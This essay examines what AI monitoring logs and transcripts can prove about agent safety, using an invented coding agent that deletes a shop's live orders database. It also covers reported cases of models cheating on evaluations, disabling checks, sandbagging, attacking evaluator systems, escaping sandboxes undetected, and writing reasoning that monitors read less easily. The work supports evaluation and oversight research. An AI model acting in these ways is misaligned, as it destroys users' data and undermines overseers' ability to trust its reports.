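# What monitoring logs can and cannot establish about AI system safety

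## What a monitoring log is and what people claim from it

A monitoring log is a record of what an AI system did while running. AI developers, outside evaluators and many businesses that use AI systems keep these logs. These groups and regulators draw conclusions about safety from them. Logging matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that work in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. An agent may take thousands of steps on a single task, and its final answer shows little about those steps.

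*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use: the instructions and messages it receives, its responses, the commands it runs, their results, and bookkeeping such as timestamps and error codes.

In an invented case, a web shop gives a coding agent one instruction, to make the failing tests in its ordering software pass. The agent lists the databases on the server and finds two, `orders` and `orders_test`. It looks up the newest entry in `orders`, which is from that morning. The agent then writes that `orders` looks like leftover test data and is blocking the update. At 14:07 it sends the command that deletes `orders`, which holds the shop's live customer orders. The server reports success, the tests pass, and the agent reports that everything works.

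The log of this run, from the instruction to the closing message, is a *transcript*. The remark about leftover test data is part of the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The deletion and the two lookups before it were *tool calls*, which are requests from the model to run an outside function such as a command, a web search or a database query. Other logs of the same afternoon may exist outside the transcript, such as the database server's own list of commands.

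*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs come partly from the task, partly from the software wrapped around the model, and partly from the company that supplies the model, so an analyst may have to piece together the full set of instructions.

Nobody reads all of these logs. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models, describes one exercise that produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. Analysts therefore use a *scanner*, a program or AI model that searches logs for a specified pattern or behaviour. A scanner can be a line of code that looks for the words `DROP DATABASE`, or a second AI model that reads each transcript and answers a question, such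 as whether the agent deleted anything without permission.

### From an event to a published statement

The event in the invented case is the deletion, a change to the data on the shop's server. Any later public claim about it depends on a record, a search, a flag and an interpretation, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The record is whatever software wrote down at the time. *Coverage* is the share of a system's activity that the logs capture and reviewers can access. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the logging left out. It also found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or its permissions. The shop could have a record of every command and still be unable to tell whether anyone had authorised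 the agent to delete databases.

The next step is to search the logs. The search's *recall* is the share of real incidents in the logs that it finds, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags. Improving one tends to worsen the other, and which to favour depends on the purpose of the search. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a coding agent deleting a database. Such deletions are rare, so people can check the flagged cases by hand, and the evaluator should design the search to miss as few deletions as possible.

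Simple searches miss more than their designers expect. Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused a task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and then found clear refusals in transcripts that contained none of these terms. A scanner for `DROP DATABASE` can similarly miss an agent that destroys a database by deleting the files underneath it.

A flag means only that a record matched the scanner's pattern. A person or model still has to use the surrounding context, above all the full instructions, to determine whether `orders` was live and whether the instruction permitted its removal. They also have to distinguish the record from commentary on it. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be useful, but an analyst who quotes it as the agent's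 own reasoning is presenting an inference as an observation, because the agent never produced that text.

The last step is the published statement, where the choice of verb can add a claim that nobody has checked. The same log could be the basis for both "The agent deleted the live orders database" and "the agent sabotaged the shop". Forensic scientists have long had this problem. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, points out that lawyers and courts may take "gripped" and "throttled" to mean different things, and asks experts to use neutral language.

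The same guidance distinguishes questions about the source of a trace, about what someone did, and about criminal liability. In the shop example, the source question is whether the 14:07 command came from the agent's session, and the activity question is whether the agent deleted live data. No database command can settle whether the agent broke a rule or whether somebody is to blame.

### Five kinds of claim

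Leek and Peng (2015) argue in *What is the question?* that the most common failure in data analysis is mistaking the type of question being asked. An analyst may treat a description of one data set as a finding about the world at large, or a correlation as a cause. People can easily make the same mistake with monitoring logs, because one transcript can prompt at least five claims that require quite different evidence.

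One kind of claim is that a specific event happened, such as "The agent deleted the live orders database at 14:07." Logs support this kind of claim best, and it needs no statistics because one well-documented case is enough. It does require assurance that the entry is genuine, that the command came from the agent and not from an employee on the same account, and that the command took effect. A success message is decent evidence that the command took effect, but finding the disk empty is better.

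**It happens at this rate.** An example is "The agent deletes a live database in one run out of 50,000." To make this kind of claim, the analyst needs a *denominator*, the number of runs, hours or users against which to count incidents. The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. If the agent had permission to delete databases in only 200 of those 50,000 runs, the rate is one in 200 among the runs where a deletion was possible.

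The claim is about the *base rate*, which is how common the behaviour is among all runs, before any search. Flagged transcripts cannot establish it, and neither can a hand-picked reading sample. Dubois and colleagues recommend over-sampling rare but important cases. This is a sensible way to learn what those cases look like, but the sample cannot show how common they are unless the analyst corrects for the over-sampling. In their table of common mistakes, Leek and Peng call treating a description as a general finding "n of 1 analysis".

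**It did not happen.** Suppose the shop searches last month's logs for deletions of a live database, gets no matches, and claims that "no agent deleted a live database last month." The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for laboratories distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which is not necessarily one. To support its claim, the shop would have to know that the logs covered the places where a deletion could occur and that the search would have caught one. To check the search, Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

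**It happened for this reason.** Someone reading a log might claim that the agent deleted a database because it mistook live data for test data, and the transcript might even contain a sentence saying so. That sentence is also model output, and whether it gives the actual cause of the deletion is a separate empirical question. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Wang and colleagues likewise treat a cause inferred from logs alone as a hypothesis, which an investigator can test by changing the suspected factor and rerunning the agent.

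In the shop's case, an investigator could restore the situation just before the deletion, rename the database `orders_live`, and rerun the model many times. If the deletions mostly stop, the confusing name probably contributed to the original deletion. This technique is called *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a point in a transcript, often after editing it, to see whether its behaviour changes.

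**It will not happen in future use.** "With the new safeguard, the agent will not delete customers' live databases." This is the claim that customers and regulators usually care about, and it is the furthest from the log, which covers one version of a model with particular tools and particular instructions in the past. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges evaluations of AI systems by three kinds of validity, and they translate readily to the shop:

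- Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. An agent that spares a database named `orders_live` may only be reacting to the name, and may take no care over live data in general.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant parts of that property. Overwriting a table or wiping the backups harms the shop as surely as deleting the database.
- External validity is whether the result carries over to other settings, such as customers with messier servers and longer tasks.

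Even with good answers on all three, "will not" is a very strong claim. Testing can support "rarely, under conditions like these", as long as someone keeps checking that the conditions are still similar.

### When a log entry favours one explanation over another

Arguments over why an incident happened usually depend on particular log entries. The *likelihood ratio*, a standard measure of how strongly an entry supports one explanation over another, is how many times more probable the entry is under the first explanation than under the second. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) quotes the rule behind this measure, the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood: an observation supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if it is more probable under A, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support.

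Two possible explanations of the shop's loss are a mix-up and an override. In a mix-up, the model mistook the live database for a test copy. In an override, the model had identified the data as live and deleted it anyway, because that was the quickest way to make the tests pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators already know of 2,000 mix-ups and 100 overrides among comparable deletions. Before anyone reads the new transcript, the odds of an override are 1 to 20.

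The transcript contains the remark that `orders` looks like leftover test data, which is tempting to read as proof of an honest mistake. But a model that overrides may write the same thing as a justification. Say the remark appears in 60% of the transcripts of each kind:

likelihood ratio = P(remark, if override) / P(remark, if mix-up) = 0.6 / 0.6 = 1

Of the transcripts that contain the remark, 60 are overrides and 1,200 are mix-ups, so the odds are still 1 to 20. The remark is equally common in both groups and so supports neither explanation, however candid it sounds. The deletion command doesn't support either explanation, because it appears in every transcript of both kinds.

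The lookup that returned an order from that morning is more informative. Suppose that 80% of the overrides contain a lookup like this and only 10% of the mix-ups do (test databases sometimes hold fresh entries too). The ratio is now 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in favour of an override. Among the transcripts with such a lookup there are 80 overrides and 200 mix-ups, so the odds have risen from 1 to 20 to 2 to 5, exactly eightfold. In general:

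odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An override is still the less likely explanation, at 80 cases in 280, or about 29%. People often hear that an entry is eight times as probable under an override and wrongly conclude that an override probably took place. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance calls this error the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, and gives experts a standard paragraph to put in their reports to prevent it.

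Real investigations seldom have 2,100 solved cases to draw on, so investigators have to estimate the probabilities from reruns or by judgement, and two investigators may reasonably disagree about them. The explanations also need to be definite enough to have probabilities. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* notes that the law of likelihood gives no general answer for composite hypotheses, which combine several possibilities. "The model is unsafe" is composite because it could mean that the model overrides in one run out of ten or one in a million. Until somebody picks a version, no log entry has a definite likelihood ratio for or against it.

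## What logs show that final scores do not

An automated grader would probably have given the web shop's coding agent full marks, because its task was to make the failing tests pass, and they passed. Most *benchmarks* for agents, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, are scored this way. A program marks the end result of each run as a pass or a fail and reports the share of passes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such a score is not credible until someone has also analysed the logs, because the score leaves out everything the agent did to reach the result.

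Anyone who deploys an agent because of its score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent got its results by acceptable means. Each assumption has proved false in documented cases.

### How a score can mislead

When a model cheats, its score can misrepresent its ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate a *time horizon* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

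If METR counts the runs in which the model cheated as failures, the model's time horizon is about 11 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure is more than 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the figure is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. By examining how the model got its results, METR avoided reporting 270 hours as a finding. It still could not determine the right number, because nobody knows how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating.

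Ability shown on a benchmark may also fail to carry over to real use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with automated grading. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the grader, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had once accepted. METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

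Kirgis and colleagues list this study among their examples from log analysis, but the maintainers read only finished code, not transcripts. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust scores, but it doesn't support reading logs.

The case for logs is stronger when an agent scores well despite taking harmful actions. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

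To find such problems reliably, Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles:

1. Decide which assumption to test, because that sets the burden of proof. A few confirmed incidents can be enough for a safety finding. A claim about how some behaviour relates to success needs much more careful counting.
2. Check that the logs contain what the question requires, such as the agent's full instructions.
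3. Write a *rubric*, an explicit procedure for labelling transcripts, and have people check the labels on transcripts that played no part in writing it.
4. Count the behaviour separately in passed and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating has not inflated the score.

### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tested their method on τ-Bench Airline, a customer service agent benchmark from the company Sierra. An AI model plays a customer, and the agent under test talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 tasks.

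The score in the study is called pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. This is a demanding standard. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will manage five in a row only about 24% of the time. For a task with n runs and c successes, the estimate is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to pick five runs out of n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the task scores 0.22.

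The researchers began with tasks that had success rates below 5% across all agents and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. If strong models fail where weaker ones pass, the grader may be faulty. The researchers developed a rubric from these tasks. They then gave two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transcripts of failed runs, the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark had caused each failure. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

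They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The last eight had database or grading errors, including a tool for cabin upgrades that changed only the price. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

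Excluding the 25 tasks would have roughly doubled the average whether they were faulty or just hard, because agents almost never passed them. Fifty tasks at 20.8% add up to 10.4 tasks' worth of success, and the remaining 25 at 40.0% add up to 10.0, so the excluded tasks contributed only 0.4, an average of 1.6% each. The search had started from tasks with very low pass rates. The rubric also required the judges to skip successful runs, so they could not find tasks that reward a wrong answer. Removing those tasks might have lowered the average.

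This depends on whether the 25 tasks really are faulty, and there is good evidence that they are. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own.

The logs also showed differences in how agents fail. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash have about the same pass^5, but on these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few to give a precise ratio, but an airline choosing between the two would want to know about the difference, which the scores don't show.

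### Refusals and cheating in government tests

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. Its researchers read a selection of failed runs, then measured simple features of all the transcripts, such as their length. One model, B4, had an unusual cluster of transcripts around 800 messages long, which made up about 30% of its total. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

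A pass rate counts all of those runs as failures to hack. This is a dangerous mistake in a safety evaluation because it makes refusal look like inability, and users sometimes find ways around refusals. UK AISI says B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but did not rerun the tasks to find out. Other models gave up, including one that wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend" and blamed missing program files.

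Cheating produces the opposite error. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old test transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in 2025, count a run as cheating when the model exploits a gap between what the evaluator wanted to measure and how the task was built. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers scored each transcript, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating.

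CAISI gives several different examples. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge, searched it for the answer and submitted that. GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check.

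Such successes were rare on most benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman found them in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% for CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack known software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of the logs contained a solution copied from newer code and 0.2% a solution that merely satisfied the tests. These figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases.

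The pooled figures also hide differences between models. All five SWE-bench Verified runs that merely satisfied the tests came from o4-mini, and they make up 1% of its 498 runs. The pooled rate is 0.2% because the other four models had no detected cases.

Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer, but no guess was right, so guessing did not inflate any model's score. The guesses would still interest an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model presents guesses as answers when it is stuck.

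### What one transcript can prove

A single transcript can refute the claim that a model never does something. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a model given a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

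That run disproves the claim that AI models never attack the systems of the people testing them. One genuine transcript is enough to do so, no matter how many uneventful runs came before or after it.

Logs prove a claim only as far as someone has verified the facts behind it, including the instructions and the setup. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* states that the instructions for Cybench did not tell models to avoid online walkthroughs. GPT-5's transcripts therefore prove that it can find a published answer and submit it, but not that it would break a rule against doing so. Similarly, the UK AISI run proves only what one model did when it faced an impossible task.

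One transcript is also very weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 10,000 times and publishes a transcript of an attack. If the model attacks in one run out of ten, the evaluator is practically certain to have an attack to publish. If it attacks in one run out of 10,000, the probability of at least one attack is still

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

One rate is a thousand times the other, but the likelihood ratio between them is only about 1.6, so a reader who sees the transcript learns almost nothing about which rate is right.

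UK AISI used an AI monitor to measure how often models tried to cheat in its test runs, and found attempts by every model it tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That figure covers everything from looking up solutions online to attacking the wrong computer, so it is not the rate of attacks on the evaluator.

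### Objections to the case for logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make final scores sufficient, because evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut that a capable agent will find. They are responding to the objection that the score would be enough if the tasks had no loopholes and the answer keys were right.

SWE-bench Verified was a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

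However, OpenAI's audit is also evidence against the word "necessary" in the title of Kirgis and colleagues' paper. OpenAI used models' attempts to pick out suspicious tasks, but the engineers who judged those tasks started from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and read transcripts only afterwards. Anyone who compares τ-Bench Airline's answer key with its policy can likewise see many of the benchmark's faults. Logs are a very good guide to where to look for faults like these, but a patient reader could find them without logs. Unforeseen shortcuts are harder to find that way, because there is often nothing to notice until an agent takes one.

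Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour in practice, and that a success which depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over to a different setting. This is their answer to the objection that an agent which succeeds by an unexpected route has still shown ability. The route can also count in the agent's favour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed because it had found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

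The objection still has some force because many of these harms are themselves outcomes. A grader could check for a wrong refund or a deleted database without reading a transcript, if its designer thought to include that check. Logs are necessary for telling apart two runs that end in exactly the same state. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. This run deserves attention because the evaluator Apollo Research found others in which o3 did underperform on purpose.

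Using AI judges to review logs may bring back the problems of automated grading, and it may be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the task, and cheaper than running more tests. They are probably right about cost, since UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement.

However, the judges made mistakes when compared with the check by hand. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. They could correct the judges because 50 tasks are few enough to check by hand. Nobody can do that with thousands of transcripts, so any conclusion drawn from them depends partly on how much the judges miss.

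## What is recorded and what is left out

If the web shop's logging software had been down on the afternoon the agent deleted `orders`, a search of that afternoon's logs would return nothing, just as it would if nothing had gone wrong. Unsearched transcripts are a smaller problem because someone can still search them.

### Where events drop out

Events are usually missing from logs for ordinary reasons, such as a default setting or the cost of storage. Much of what a log captures also depends on where the recorder sits. Wang and colleagues distinguish *integrated instrumentation*, which is recording code inside the agent's own software, from *boundary interception*, which records traffic outside that software as it passes through a tool, a gateway or the operating system. Suppose the shop's agent writes and runs a clean-up script that sends fifty commands to the database. Recording code inside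 the agent's software may capture only one tool call. A recorder at the database captures all fifty commands, but if the agent shares an account with two employees, the shop can't tell who sent them.

The choice of event types matters as much. Many databases log changes but not reads, because reads are far more numerous. Such a log would show the deletion of `orders` but not the lookup that returned an order from that morning, so the shop would have a record of the harm but not the best clue to its cause.

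Operators with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of sessions. This does little damage if they know how they drew the sample. Say an operator has 100,000 sessions and keeps all 1,000 that ended in an error, plus a random 1% of the other 99,000, which is 990. Reviewers find 42 harmful sessions among these 1,990, a rate of 2.1%. But 40 of the 42 ended in an error, and the other two come from the random sample, where each session stands for 100. The estimate for all sessions is therefore

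40 + 2 × 100 = 240, or 0.24%

The estimate is rough because most of it comes from two sessions, but the operator could not have made it without the sampling rates.

A crash can erase the record of a harmful event that had the same cause. Some software saves the log only when a run ends, so a run that crashes leaves no log. For example, an agent that wipes the disk it is running on would destroy the data and the log together. The usual remedy is to send a log entry to another machine before each action. A crash then leaves a partial log, which is a sign that something may have gone wrong. Evaluators lose this evidence if they discard every run that ended in a technical error.

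An operator may delete logs after a set retention period. If a shop deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains 45 days after a session, the shop no longer has a log of that session. Some operators keep flagged sessions longer than the rest. This preserves evidence about known incidents, but the operator can't calculate what share of sessions were flagged unless it also keeps a count of those it deleted.

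Privacy redaction removes part of a record. For example, software that blanks out names, addresses and dates could remove the order date that showed an agent was working with live data. Under a *zero-retention contract*, the company that supplies the model agrees not to store any of a customer's inputs or outputs after the model has answered. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. But if the supplier later discovers a fault in its model, it can't search those customers' sessions for it, and if the customers keep no logs either, nobody can. These customers probably also use agents for different work than others do, so the remaining sessions are not a fair sample of all sessions.

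Finally, some effects occur on systems the operator does not log. When an agent runs code on someone else's server, the operator can log the request and the reply, but anything else the code does there will appear, at best, in the other party's logs.

A record may also be present but false, a problem that investigators mostly tackle by comparing logs with one another.

### Reasoning that is never written down

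A transcript can contain every command and message but lack the reasoning behind them, sometimes because the supplier did not pass on the reasoning that the model wrote down. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what suppliers returned to their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A customer who accepts that default has a log with no reasoning in it, even if the supplier keeps a copy.

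Reasoning that the model never wrote down is a harder case than crashed runs and expired logs, but it belongs with them because in each case something relevant happened and the investigator has no record of it.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the institute's tests of unreleased models showed several of the properties that monitorability depends on weakening. Some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to the accompanying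 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Among other things, the institute measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The researchers express difficulty as the estimated time a strong competition student would need, not the time the model takes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it had reached about six minutes.

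*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate based on a wider range of tasks. It puts the model's time horizon without a chain of thought between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set, leaving few hard tasks to measure it against. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed seven minutes well ahead of that prediction and may have passed 30.

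In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and its *controllability*, meaning how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. They found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the purpose of the first stage of training is to lower it. Some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

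Wang and his colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. If they are right about perplexity, part of the problem comes from building better models, and a developer can't remove that part by dropping one bad training method.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may not do so in practice. UK AISI also measured controllability by asking models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but according to 凤凰网科技 they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, and the institute gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

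Another of its tests gives some idea of how much a monitor can catch from a record of actions without the reasoning. The researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor reviewed only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, was 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The researchers also ran the test with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

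Monitoring can change what a model writes. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's published description of GPT-6 Astra, which refers to shorter reasoning that often leaves out or weakens "the evidence the monitor needs". These gaps are especially harmful because they fall where an investigator most needs the text.

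The lack of an admission in a chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence against an override than it used to be. Suppose the reasoning of a model that knowingly deletes live data includes an admission 80% of the time, and the reasoning of a confused model never does. A transcript without an admission is then 0.2 times as likely under an override as under a mix-up, which lowers the odds of an override from 1:20 to 1:100. If a newer model's reasoning includes the admission only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 and the odds fall only to about 1:29.

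### How much the missing records could hide

How much a gap matters depends on why it is there. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard way of thinking about this in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Let Y stand for whether a session was harmful, R for whether the operator has a log of it, and X for whatever the operator knows about every session, logged or not, such as its length. The records are *missing at random* if

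P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X)

The equation means that, once the analyst takes X into account, harmful sessions are no more likely to lose their logs than harmless ones. The name *missing at random* is a little misleading, because the losses can follow a pattern. Long sessions may lose far more logs than short ones, for example, and the analyst can correct for that. If the equation fails, the records are *missing not at random*. The agent that wipes its own disk is a clear case, because the harmful act also destroys the log.

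Take an operator with 100,000 sessions and logs of 90,000, of which 90 were harmful. (Assume for now that reviewers found every harmful session in the logs.) The rate among logged sessions is 0.1%. The rate among all sessions is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × u = 0.09% + 0.1u

where u is the unknown rate among the 10,000 sessions without logs. If none of those was harmful, the true rate is 0.09%. If all of them were, it is 10.09%. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as *worst-case bounds*, for surveys and social programmes in which some people's outcomes are missing.

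The gap between the two bounds is ten percentage points, which is the share of sessions without logs. More traffic would not narrow it if coverage stayed the same, even at 100 million sessions. This is a particular problem for rare events, because even with 99% coverage the gap would be one percentage point, ten times the rate among logged sessions.

Nobody seriously believes that all 10,000 unlogged sessions were harmful. To rule that out, however, the operator has to assume or find out something about them, and the answer depends heavily on what:

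| What the operator assumes about the 10,000 unlogged sessions | Harmful sessions among them | Rate among all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10,000 | 0.09% to 10.09% |
| They were at least as harmful as the logged ones | 10 to 10,000 | 0.10% to 10.09% |
| In 8,000 of them, the agent had no tools and could do no harm of this kind | 0 to 2,000 | 0.09% to 2.09% |
| Their rate was at most ten times the logged rate | 0 to 100 | 0.09% to 0.19% |
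| Their rate was the same as in logged sessions of similar length | about 40 | about 0.13% |
| Their rate was the same as in the logged sessions overall | about 10 | about 0.10% |

The row on session length shows how to use records that are missing at random. Suppose that 75,000 of the logged sessions were short, with 15 harmful, and 15,000 were long, with 75 harmful. The rates are 0.02% and 0.5%. If 2,000 of the unlogged sessions were short and 8,000 long, the expected number of harmful sessions among them is

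2,000 × 0.0002 + 8,000 × 0.005 = 40.4

An operator who ignored length would expect only ten, because the losses fell mostly on the riskier sessions.

The assumption about tools is the kind to look for first, because the operator can check it against each session's settings. The assumption in the last row gives the most precise answer but has the least support. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

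The logged sessions cannot show whether the unlogged ones were similar. If the logs of half the harmful sessions were lost, there were 180 harmful sessions and the true rate is 0.18%. The operator would still have the same 90,000 logs, including 90 from harmful sessions.

Evidence from outside the logs can limit how high the rate of harm in the unlogged sessions could be. Suppose customers still have their own copies, and the operator picks 300 of the unlogged sessions at random, obtains all 300 and finds nothing harmful. If 1% of the unlogged sessions had been harmful, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would have been 0.99^300, or about 5%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% were harmful, which puts the overall rate at no more than 0.19%. Assuming "at most ten times the logged rate" gives the same ceiling, but here evidence supports it. The calculation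 requires all 300 sessions. If 40 customers have lost their copies too, the operator again has missing sessions it cannot check, though fewer of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. The recorded events must be relevant to one of three purposes: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, tracking its performance after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

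The Article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For most systems, the Article does not specify which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor the system in operation.

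These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

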